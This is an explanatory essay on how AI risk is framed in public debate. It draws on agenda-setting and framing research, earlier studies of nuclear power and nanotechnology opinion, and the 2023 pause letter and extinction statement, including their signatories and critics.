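# How AI companies and governments frame AI risk, and what this does to public attention

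## Attention, salience, concern and framing: what they mean and how they are measured

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate and buy it, describe the technology to the public in conflicting ways. They sometimes warn that it could lead to human extinction. At other times they promise medicines and economic growth, or describe a race that one country has to win against another. Researchers who study how these messages affect the public draw on political science and communication studies, where scholars have disagreed for more than half a century about how much news coverage shapes opinion. Much of that disagreement comes from using "opinion" to mean several things.

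Two American polls from the autumn of 2026 show how much the measured level of concern about AI depends on the question. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% of adults held that view, and that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of what Americans regard as the country's main problem, only 1% of respondents named "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. The results are compatible because respondents in the first poll were asked to judge AI specifically, whereas Gallup lets respondents choose the subject. Someone who is sincerely uneasy about AI may well think of the government first, as many Americans do.

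### Four things a survey can measure

Public attention is how much people notice and follow a subject. Researchers count page views, searches or news stories, or they ask people whether they follow the subject. None of these measures what people think of the subject, and a count of news stories does not even show that anyone read them. Counts from social media are also hard to compare over time because the people posting change from week to week. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million tweets about the chatbot ChatGPT from the two months after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. The tone grew more critical, mostly because new people joined the discussion rather than because early users changed their minds. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join early and praise ChatGPT, while people in writing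 occupations joined later and were more sceptical. An analyst who looked only at the average tone would have concluded that the public was turning against ChatGPT.

Salience is the weight people give a subject relative to others. The standard measure is an open-ended question, which Gallup (2026) worded in July as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) objected that the answers combine how important an issue is to a person (I) with how much of a problem it is at the moment (P), meaning how far policy or conditions fall short of what the person wants. Respondents name the issue for which the product, I × P, is highest.

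Suppose a voter gives AI an importance of 0.3 and a problem score of 2, for a product of 0.6, and gives prices 0.4 and 3, for a product of 1.2. The voter answers "prices". If inflation then eases and the problem score for prices drops to 1, their product falls to 0.4 and the answer becomes "AI", even though neither AI nor the voter's view of it has changed. Gallup's historical series behaves somewhat like this. Wlezien found that between 1973 and 2000, mentions of the economy rose when leading economic indicators worsened. It is also hard to give a problem score to a danger that lies mostly in the future. Answers can be hard to classify too, since a respondent who fears losing work to AI may simply say "jobs".

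Concern is how worried people say they are about a stated outcome, whether or not they think about it often. Surveys usually measure it with a scale from "not at all" to "very" worried, or with a yes-or-no question about one outcome. For example, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier. That figure tells us about concern over jobs but little about concern over extinction or misinformation. A more serious weakness is that the question supplies the subject and respondents give up nothing by saying they are worried, so they can say they are very worried about ten things in a row, including some they had not thought about before the survey.

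Policy preference is what people want done, such as pausing development or passing a licensing law. The wording of a question can strongly affect the preferences people report. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, gives examples. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Question order also affects answers. In an older survey, 36% would let Communist reporters work in the United States, but the share rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters in. A question about pausing AI is open to the same effects, and it may leave out how long the pause would last or what it would cost. Concern about AI is also not enough to infer a policy preference, since a person may fear AI and still oppose a pause because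 they expect another country to continue development.

### Agenda setting

Agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which subjects people think are important, as distinct from their opinions on those subjects. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press may seldom dictate opinions but is "stunningly successful" at determining which subjects its readers think about.

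McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the 1968 American presidential campaign. Between 18 September and 6 October they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They included only people who had not definitely decided how to vote, assuming these voters were the most open to campaign information. Each voter listed what they saw as the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were talking about. Over the same weeks the researchers collected the political content of the nine news sources that served the town (four regional dailies, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening news on NBC and CBS) and sorted it into 15 categories. They also classified items as major or minor. A television story, for instance, counted as major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three.

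They then compared how much emphasis the media and the voters gave each main issue. The correlation was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters who leaned towards a candidate had a list of issues that was closer to the news as a whole than to the news about that candidate.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. McCombs and Shaw's breakdown of issue coverage has only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and a very high correlation is easier to get with so few data points. Because the correlations compare issues rather than people, they also cannot show that any particular voter who saw more stories about crime came to care more about it. Editors might have been following their readers, or both might have been following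 events. McCombs and Shaw conceded that the correlations did not prove an effect, though they thought readers were less likely to have influenced editors, because none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, used experiments to address causal direction, controlling the coverage to see whether viewers' priorities followed.

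Agenda-setting theory predicts that heavy coverage of AI will make the issue more salient. It doesn't predict whether people will become more worried about AI or want a pause in its development.

### Framing

Two newspapers can put AI on the front page equally often and still give their readers different ideas of it, because they frame it differently. The usual definition of framing comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters using it treated a foreign civil war as a problem, attributed it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side. A text need not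 contain all four elements.

Entman calls this prominence "salience", meaning how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. The term can be confusing because pollsters use it for how a whole subject ranks among other subjects.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage presented a real dispute between going to war immediately and trying sanctions first. Even people who followed the coverage closely could remain unaware of a third option, negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Reporters left it out because almost nobody in the political elite argued for it and they did not treat outside critics as newsworthy.

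Druckman distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. The first, an equivalency effect, occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and 72% of the group chose the certain option. A second group was given the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

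An emphasis effect occurs when a speaker stresses one relevant consideration over another. People may judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. These descriptions are not interchangeable, because each raises something the other omits. Nearly all public argument about AI involves this kind of emphasis. "AI could cure cancer" and "AI could escape human control" are separate claims that could both be true, whereas "a 5% chance of catastrophe" and "a 95% chance of avoiding it" are equivalent wordings of one claim.

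The distinction affects how we should judge the audience. People who reverse their choice when "saved" becomes "die" have a preference that rests on something arbitrary, but people who become more cautious after hearing about a risk they had not considered may be reasoning well. Druckman concluded in his review that citizens mostly use frames competently. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

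### The issue-attention cycle

Agenda setting and framing both concern what happens while a subject is in the news. The economist Anthony Downs was interested in why it does not stay there. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems follows a cycle that owes more to the way media and public interact than to changes in the problem itself. The cycle has five stages:

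1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has not taken much notice.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, or something else, make the public suddenly aware of the problem. Alarm comes together with confidence that society can solve it fairly soon.
3. Realizing the cost of significant progress. People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, partly because the arrangements behind the problem also benefit many of them. Downs's example is the car, which causes smog and congestion and which millions of people want to keep driving.
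4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and others get bored. Meanwhile a newer problem is usually entering its own second stage.
5. The post-problem stage. The subject drops into a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Institutions and programmes from the second and third stages tend to survive, and the subject keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before its discovery.

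Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if only a minority suffers from it, it arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it has no lasting power to excite. AI clearly meets the second condition. It is harder to say whether it meets the first, because a forecast of human extinction describes a harm that no one suffers now and that everyone would suffer if it came true.

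The fourth stage is a reason not to treat attention as a measure of concern. A person who avoids a subject because it is frightening will search for it and read about it less, but will be as worried as before. The timing of a burst of attention also has some political importance. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's account, which he had not based on quantitative data, against the record of American government organisations. Organisational activity peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern.

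### Attention as a predictor of concern

An attention-based model is any account that predicts opinion about a subject mainly from how much attention or coverage it receives. The simplest version is a straight line:

concern = a + b × attention

Suppose concern is the percentage of people who say they are very worried about AI, and attention is the number of news stories about it in a week. Then *a* is the level of concern when there is no coverage, and *b* is the number of percentage points that each additional story adds. With invented values of *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.05, the model predicts 30% concern in a week with 200 stories and 40% in a week with 400. Doubling coverage adds *b* times the original number of stories, which is 10 percentage points here, and it doubles concern only if *a* is zero.

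The relationship cannot stay linear indefinitely, because two more doublings, to 1,600 stories, would bring these figures to 100%, and a third would push them past it. One fix is to use the logarithm of attention, so that each doubling adds the same number of percentage points, but this also needs a ceiling.

The harder problems are with the equation's assumptions. It treats concern as a response to coverage, but readers' worry may also lead editors to cover a story. It gives *b* the same value for everyone. The Chapel Hill correlations support the equation less than they may seem to, because they belong to one with salience on the left-hand side. The equation also has no term for the content of the coverage. The sociologist Allan Mazur's coverage hypothesis would justify that omission, since it holds that more coverage of a disputed technology turns people against it even when the coverage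 is balanced. But if *b* is positive for alarming stories and negative for reassuring ones, coverage could double, with the increase split equally between the two, and concern might not change.

Four frames recur in the public argument over AI. Entman's elements help to tell them apart:

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Existential risk: human extinction or a permanent loss of human control | Systems that outrun their makers' ability to control them | Continuing at the present speed is reckless | A slowdown, a pause or strict oversight |
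| Immediate harm | Bias, misinformation and job loss, now or soon | Companies' choices about what to build and sell | The people who pay the cost did not choose it | Liability, worker protection, limits on use |
| Near-term benefit | Illness, slow growth and drudgery that AI could relieve | Excessive caution and regulation | Delay wastes an opportunity | Investment, adoption and light rules |
| Race with a rival | Another country or company getting there first | The rival's progress, or restraint at home | Falling behind is dangerous | Faster development and limits on the rival |

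Speakers often combine these frames. For example, an executive can combine the catastrophe and race frames by saying that AI might kill everyone, so a careful company should build it first.

Similar categories were in use before the current dispute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames it named AI Competition, Killer Robots, Economic Gold Rush and World Without Work. AI Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Killer Robots was nearly as common as AI Competition in 2015 but was the rarest of the four by 2020. More than 95% of the articles used none of these frames, and many were ordinary financial reporting. A researcher who measures attention by counting every article that mentions AI therefore gives routine financial reports the same weight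 as warnings of human extinction.

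## Nuclear power and nanotechnology: earlier tests of whether coverage drives opinion

Before AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology gave researchers good opportunities to study how people form views about a technology they cannot evaluate for themselves. Hardly anyone can judge a nuclear reactor's safety from its design, and nuclear power went through decades of heavy coverage and several accidents. In the early 2000s, few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, the engineering of objects measured in billionths of a metre, so researchers could give people some of their first information about it and see how they reacted.

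In *Nuclear Power* (1983), Cohen and Lichter noted that most scientific experts still strongly supported nuclear energy while public opposition had grown, and they attributed much of the change to activists and the mass media. A simple explanation, based on the attention equation from the previous section, is that more coverage produced more concern.

### Mazur's coverage hypothesis

Allan Mazur published his coverage hypothesis, a version of this explanation, in the early 1980s. *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* (Gutteling, 2005) quotes his claim that "media attention tends to elicit a conservative public bias", where "conservative" means cautious.

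The effect should appear even when reports are balanced or reassuring. Suppose a newspaper gives equal space to an engineer who calls a reactor safe and a critic who says it could leak. The article makes some readers think about leaks for the first time, and merely mentioning a problem may make it seem more likely. Readers who cannot tell which expert is right can also decide that it is safer to do without the technology.

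Mazur's own evidence was indirect. He compared the amount of coverage with signs of public reaction, such as the size of demonstrations in a given year or the number of threatening letters. These are awkward measures because large demonstrations attract coverage themselves, which produces some of the correlation. Demonstrators are also a small, committed minority, and a bigger march may reflect better organisation rather than wider opposition.

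Mazur also looked at the fluoridation of drinking water in the United States between 1945 and 1980. According to *Balanced Journalism Amplifies Minority Positions* (Kiss, Perrella and Rath, 2018), he showed that opposition stayed low and stable while coverage declined, and inferred, without demonstrating it, that heavy coverage would not increase support. That inference is weaker than the main hypothesis, which is that coverage raises opposition. The finding also fits the hypothesis poorly, because a decline in coverage should have lowered opposition unless opposition was already about as low as it could go.

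Kiss and colleagues found a better illustration in Waterloo, Ontario, where residents voted in 2010, by 50.3% to 49.7%, to stop fluoridating their water after 44 years. Of the 49 news articles and editorials they analysed from the local daily, 29 were neutral, 11 critical and 9 supportive. The reporter recalled covering the story as "a tug-of-war between two opposing sides", although most scientific evidence favoured one side. *Fluoridation Advocacy in Referendums where Media Coverage is Balanced, yet Biased* (Curiel, Sanders and colleagues, 2018) analysed 234 articles about 11 referendums and described a similar pattern.

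The Waterloo case is consistent with Mazur's mechanism but does not establish it. Kiss and colleagues studied the newspaper and interviewed five people, but they did not survey voters about what they had read. Opponents also organised earlier, the mayor confirmed her support for fluoridation only about two weeks before the vote, and all three of her rivals opposed it. Any of these could have decided such a close result.

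Mazur later extended the idea to public problems in general and called it the quantity of coverage theory. Global warming roughly follows the pattern he described. Coverage and concern climbed until about 1990, waned, reached new highs in 2006 and fell again after 2010, and these swings did not track atmospheric temperature. By 2006, however, Americans had also split over climate along political lines, which a single national curve does not show.

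It is hard to tell from nuclear accidents whether coverage drives opinion, because an accident produces coverage and bad news at the same time. Perko, Turcanu and Gennen (2012), in *Media reporting and changes in public opinion after Fukushima*, cite a series of studies in which accidents reduced support for nuclear energy, and polls in which support fell in many countries after the 2011 disaster in Japan. But people who turned against reactors may have been responding sensibly to what they had learned, and they might have done so after one article as readily as after fifty. The response also varied by country. In France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country, opposition did not show a sustained increase after Fukushima.

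When coverage of a risk increases, the amount of alarming content usually increases too. One of the seven principles in Sandman's *Media Coverage of Risk Controversies* (1994) is that alarming content about risk is more common than reassuring or intermediate content, except perhaps during a crisis. A rise in opposition after a burst of ordinary news therefore cannot show that balanced coverage would have had the same effect.

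Gutteling wrote that many researchers had cited Mazur's hypothesis over more than two decades, but nobody had published new data on it. He tested it with material from an international biotechnology project, studying media content and public reactions in one research design, and the data did not support it. The result for climate coverage was mixed. *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, an article from the American science writers' association NASW, discusses Craig Trumbo's analysis of how coverage and concern changed over time and concludes that coverage may affect policy makers more than the public.

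Experiments can vary how much information a story contains while keeping its tone constant. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) reports three experiments with invented newspaper stories. In the largest, 595 New Jersey residents read about a chemical spill, and some versions had several extra paragraphs on exposure and toxicology. If Mazur is right, the extra paragraphs should have worried readers even if experts would find them reassuring, but they had no detectable effect on how risky the spill seemed. This is a weak test, though, because readers of the longer versions did not rate them as more detailed, and a few paragraphs in one story are a poor substitute for months of coverage.

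The same experiments showed that the behaviour of the people in charge could strongly affect how serious a risk seemed. In one, 156 residents read about leaking barrels of chemicals. They rated the seriousness of the risk at 2.65 on a six-point scale when officials were open and the community was calm, and at 4.96 when officials were evasive and the community was furious, although the technical information was identical. The effect was much smaller in the spill experiment, which used less extreme stories, but it was still larger than the barely noticeable effect of making the spill itself about a hundred thousand times worse.

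Together, these studies support a loose version of Mazur's hypothesis, in which opposition often rises during bursts of coverage. They offer little evidence that the amount of coverage alone causes this rise.

### How the frames around nuclear power changed

News coverage of nuclear power was very different in 1980 from what it had been in 1955. Gamson and Modigliani (1989), in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, traced the change through television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns from 1945 onwards. They sorted the material into "interpretive packages", each made up of a central frame and the metaphors, images and catchphrases that let a speaker evoke the whole idea in a few words.

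In the first decades the main package was progress. Its supporters presented civilian nuclear power as a triumph of American ingenuity and, in the words of *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom*, a "technofix" for energy scarcity and dependence. Rival packages gained ground in the 1970s. In one, which Gamson and Modigliani called public accountability, companies put profit first and answered to nobody. In another, runaway, people had set the technology going and could no longer control it. In a third, the devil's bargain, nuclear power brought real benefits but would have terrible consequences later.

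The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 made "accountability" and "runaway" the main frames for nuclear power, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and journalists looked for construction flaws and incompetent management at other plants. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened these frames, and the trend began to reverse only in 2001, under the Bush administration.

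Opponents changed their arguments too. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that adapts Gamson and Modigliani's method, identifies four successive anti-nuclear packages over 34 years: Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. It divides the period at events that gave opponents an opportunity.

Gamson and Modigliani used this history to help explain several patterns in the polls. One supports Mazur's account, because support for nuclear power rebounded after a burst of publicity died out. Two others are harder to explain by the amount of coverage. Support had begun to fall before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot explain the whole decline. People were also more willing to support nuclear power in general than a plant in their own community, and the amount of coverage cannot explain that gap because the same person gives both answers after seeing the same news.

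Gamson and Modigliani treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems in which people construct meaning. In their account, citizens combine the packages they find in the news with their own experience and what they hear in conversation. This theory is plausible but hard to refute, because a researcher who already knows how the polls moved can usually find a package that fits the change.

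According to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, attention to the risks of nuclear energy in Switzerland remained high less than a year after the accident, while coverage of its benefits had returned to roughly its earlier level. A simple count of articles would have shown continued heavy attention but missed the recovery in coverage of benefits, so it is still worth separating the two frames.

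### Nanotechnology: opinions without much knowledge

Nanotechnology let researchers study an earlier stage, before most people had heard the arguments. In *The public and nanotechnology*, Scheufele and Lewenstein (2005) used a national telephone survey to study how people form opinions about a technology they know very little about. The survey dates from 2004 and covered 706 American adults, according to a review by NISE Net, a network for public education about nanotechnology. Scheufele and Lewenstein found that people form opinions even without relevant scientific information. They argued that people rely heavily on mental shortcuts, often supplied by the mass media.

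Scheufele uses air travel to explain the reasoning. Passengers do not study aircraft engineering before they fly. Some choose a large airline over a small, cheap one, and many trust regulators to keep planes safe. The political scientist Samuel Popkin calls this "low-information rationality". Learning a subject properly takes time, and one citizen's opinion has little effect, so it makes sense to rely on whatever information is easiest to get.

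The easiest way to judge a new technology may be to compare it with a familiar one. A 2005 report from the Pew Charitable Trusts found that people who lacked balanced information about nanotechnology often compared it with asbestos, dioxin, Agent Orange or nuclear power. Someone who thinks of nanotechnology as the next asbestos can worry about it without knowing any chemistry. In UW–Madison's *Study examines public attitudes on nanotechnology*, Scheufele concluded that scientists should take their message to the mainstream media before opponents seized the initiative, as opponents of biotechnology had done.

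If people rely on cues, coverage of a disputed technology can push opinion either way, whereas in Mazur's account it pushes opinion towards caution. Reliance on cues may also give early coverage an unusually large effect, because people have little else to go on.

The survey cannot show that the media cues came first. People who already like science probably read more about it, so a link between reading and support could run in either direction. In *The Influence of Knowledge and Deference Toward Scientific Authority*, Lee and Scheufele used survey data on 706 people to examine whether media use affects attitudes through knowledge and through a general willingness to defer to scientists. Their model is more detailed, but data collected at one moment still cannot show which came first.

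### An experiment with balanced information

In polls on nanotechnology, few people said they knew much about the subject, but those who did were substantially more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators found this encouraging, and it led to the "familiarity hypothesis", the prediction that support would grow as more people learned about nanotechnology. This reverses the attention equation, since more attention would mean less concern.

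Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested the prediction in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008; in print in *Nature Nanotechnology*, February 2009). They gave balanced information about nanotechnology's possible risks and benefits to one group of Americans but not to a comparison group, then looked at how each group weighed the risks against the benefits. The sample was 1,862 people according to the journal article and 1,850 according to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group that ran the study.

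The researchers also measured each person's cultural outlook on two scales. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, and the other from individualistic (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after its members). The theory behind the scales, cultural cognition, predicts that people will credit or dismiss evidence of a risk in ways that fit their view of how society should be organised. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* explains that individualists tend to be sceptical of claims that a technology is dangerous because widespread acceptance of the danger would give governments grounds to restrict commerce and industry, which individualists value.

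A research brief by the same team, available from the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), reports that people who read the same information reacted differently depending on their values. Compared with people who had received no information, readers with hierarchical and individualistic values became more inclined to see the benefits as greater than the risks, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values became less inclined to do so.

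The experiment also offered an explanation for the encouraging polls. People who said they were familiar with nanotechnology were disproportionately hierarchical and individualistic. Their outlook probably led them both to learn about the technology and to approve of it, so familiarity need not have caused the approval. If so, informing other people would not lead them to the same views.

A hypothetical country shows why this is a problem for the attention equation. It has two groups of equal size, and 30% of each group is worried about a technology. The coefficient *b* is 0.10 for the first group and −0.06 for the second. If the news media publish 200 more stories, concern rises by 20 points to 50% in the first group and falls by 12 points to 18% in the second. The national average rises from 30% to 34%. An analyst who fits one coefficient to the whole country will get a *b* of 0.02 and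 conclude that coverage hardly matters, even though it has opened a 32-point gap between the groups.

The single coefficient also depends on each group's share of the population. If the first group made up 30% of the population and the second 70%, the average effect would be 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × (−0.06) = −0.012, and more coverage would appear to reassure people, even though each group reacts as before. A model with one coefficient may still predict the national average if the population and the content of the news stay much the same, but it cannot safely be applied to another country or a different set of readers.

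### Objections to the experiment

Critics can object to how the team measured cultural outlook. Scales for hierarchy and individualism overlap with party and ideology, and a person's views on government interference are close to their views on regulating a new technology. The result might then show only that people who dislike regulation see little to regulate, which would be unsurprising. The comparison group partly answers this objection. If overlapping questions were the whole explanation, outlook should have predicted opinion about equally well with or without the information, but the information widened the gap between the groups. This does not settle whether "culture" is the right name for what the scales measure. A researcher who used party instead might have found something similar, and the result would still be a problem for the single-coefficient model.

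Another objection is that participants saw the information once and then answered a survey. Real coverage lasts for months, comes with events and conversations, and may have effects that fade or build up. Kahan and colleagues can reasonably reply that people choose what to read outside an experiment. The Cultural Cognition Project argues that cultural predispositions guide how people search for information as well as how they interpret it, which could widen the division. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of fifty years of research written to guide nuclear communication, also offers some support. It concludes that opinion on nuclear energy is mostly a proxy for partisan, ideological and cultural identities.

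Nanotechnology never provided much of a test outside the laboratory. *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies* (Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele, 2012) found that English-language print media barely mentioned one controversial event in the field, although online outlets covered it more. The experiment therefore shows how people can divide when they receive information, but it doesn't show that they will divide over every technology, and they have few occasions to do so when a subject rarely makes the news.

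The team ran a second experiment with some 1,600 American adults, reported in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*. People again divided along cultural lines, but this time the researchers also varied who made the arguments. The division grew when an advocate who shared people's values argued for the side they already leaned toward and an advocate with opposing values argued for the other. When the advocates swapped positions, people tended to follow the one who shared their values, even against their usual inclination. A third study, which the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies published, examined whether the framing of a message could widen or narrow the division.

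The second result strengthens the case against a single coefficient but complicates the original explanation. If changing the speaker can reverse the pattern, people's values do not determine their view of a technology in advance. Much depends on who takes which side first. The evidence is weaker because it all comes from one team studying one technology.

### What each account predicts for a new technology

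The four accounts are easiest to tell apart when coverage rises sharply and gives both sides similar space. Mazur would expect opposition to increase across the population, while Kahan and colleagues would expect groups with different outlooks to disagree more, perhaps with little change in average opinion. If people rely on media cues, those who know least should change their opinions most, toward the most prominent cue. If frames matter most, a change in what the stories are about should have more effect than the rise in coverage.

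A fair test needs repeated polls with the same wording and a separate record of the amount of coverage and the frames it used. It also needs results broken down by outlook or party and by knowledge, because national averages alone can rule out very little.

| Account | Prediction for AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage hypothesis (Mazur) | Opposition rises with the volume of coverage, even when coverage is balanced, and falls back when coverage subsides | Coverage surges and opposition stays flat, or coverage subsides and opposition keeps rising |
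| Changing frames (Gamson and Modigliani) | Opinion shifts after a new frame becomes dominant, even if the number of stories stays the same | The dominant frame changes and opinion does not follow |
| Media cues (Scheufele and Lewenstein) | People with little knowledge move towards the most prominent cue, whether alarming or reassuring | People with little knowledge ignore a prominent cue, or move no more than well-informed people |
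| Cultural cognition (Kahan and colleagues) | The same information moves groups apart, in directions that depend on their values and on who is speaking | Groups with different values move together, even when they identify the speakers with one side |

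## The extinction warnings of 2023

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations published open letters about the dangers of AI within ten weeks of each other. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had been asking the public much the same question about AI since 2021, so we can use the letters to test the predictions drawn from nuclear power and nanotechnology. The test is rough because much else happened in AI during those months.

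### A letter with demands and a statement without any

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, came from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival. It asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent experts could audit.

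Other researchers soon objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harm the industry was already causing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary*. But the letter covers both. Its four central questions are about propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation, though the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

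The letter has all four elements that Entman listed for a frame. The problem is "profound risks to society and humanity", the cause is a race between labs, the judgement is that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, and the remedy is the pause.

The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May and is a single sentence of 22 words. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains a problem and a judgement about its importance, but no cause, and the only remedy is the word "mitigating".

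The statement was deliberately short. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, thought that a longer text could bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped the statement would lead others to think about policy.

### Who signed

The early signatories of the pause letter included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names by 29 March. Later counts differ, with 31,810 signatures on the institute's page and over 50,000 in other accounts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was listed at first, but the company told reporters that he had not signed, according to Carrier Management (2023). The Center for AI Safety later confirmed the signatories of its own statement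 by email or personal contact.

Altman signed the extinction statement, as did Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Meyer lists all three among the leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had recently left Google. Musk and Wozniak had signed the letter but did not sign the statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. Bengio and Emad Mostaque, then the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed both texts.

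Business Insider reported that Altman had agreed with parts of the pause letter but complained that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it left out the pause. Meyer thought its lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to people like Altman, because the statement made the technology sound powerful without limiting what their companies could do.

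Which text the labs signed reveals little about their motives. A company that wanted free publicity would sign the statement and refuse the pause, but so would one whose leaders feared extinction and expected competitors to ignore a pause. The choice does show that the labs would endorse the catastrophe frame once it came without a remedy that required a sacrifice from them.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

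Many people who signed the pause letter did not expect a pause either. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. The two students wrote to the first hundred with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

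Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a few had barely endorsed the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". An anonymous signatory had not read all of it. What they shared was a wish for someone to take notice. Struckman and Kupiec identify three intended audiences:

- Developers, who might want to slow down but fear losing ground to competitors. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution.
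- Regulators. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
- The public. Joe Kwon, a researcher, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

Their worries were also more ordinary than the letter's most alarming passages suggest. They talked about misinformation, people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and a large majority did not envision an apocalypse.

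This evidence has limits. About a quarter of the people the students contacted replied, and those who had thought hard about their reasons may have been the most willing to talk. Most of the dated interviews took place in late April and early May, after the letter had attracted enormous publicity, so signatories could easily say that publicity had been the aim all along. Still, people gain little by admitting they signed a letter they disagreed with, so these admissions are fairly credible.

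The interviews suggest that the signatories' opinions differed more than a long list of names would indicate. The same was true of the second text, the extinction statement. The astronomer Martin Rees signed it, but according to Physics World he later explained that he worried less about a takeover by a superintelligent machine than about relying too much on large interconnected systems, such as power grids. A newspaper reader who saw only the list of names could not have known this.

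### The charge that the warnings serve the companies

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial's main charges in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to answer them.

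Bristow and colleagues list several ways this could work. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which is good publicity, and makes the work sound important, which helps with recruitment. It also lets executives present themselves as the best people to advise governments, and lets companies call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding questions about copyright or surveillance.

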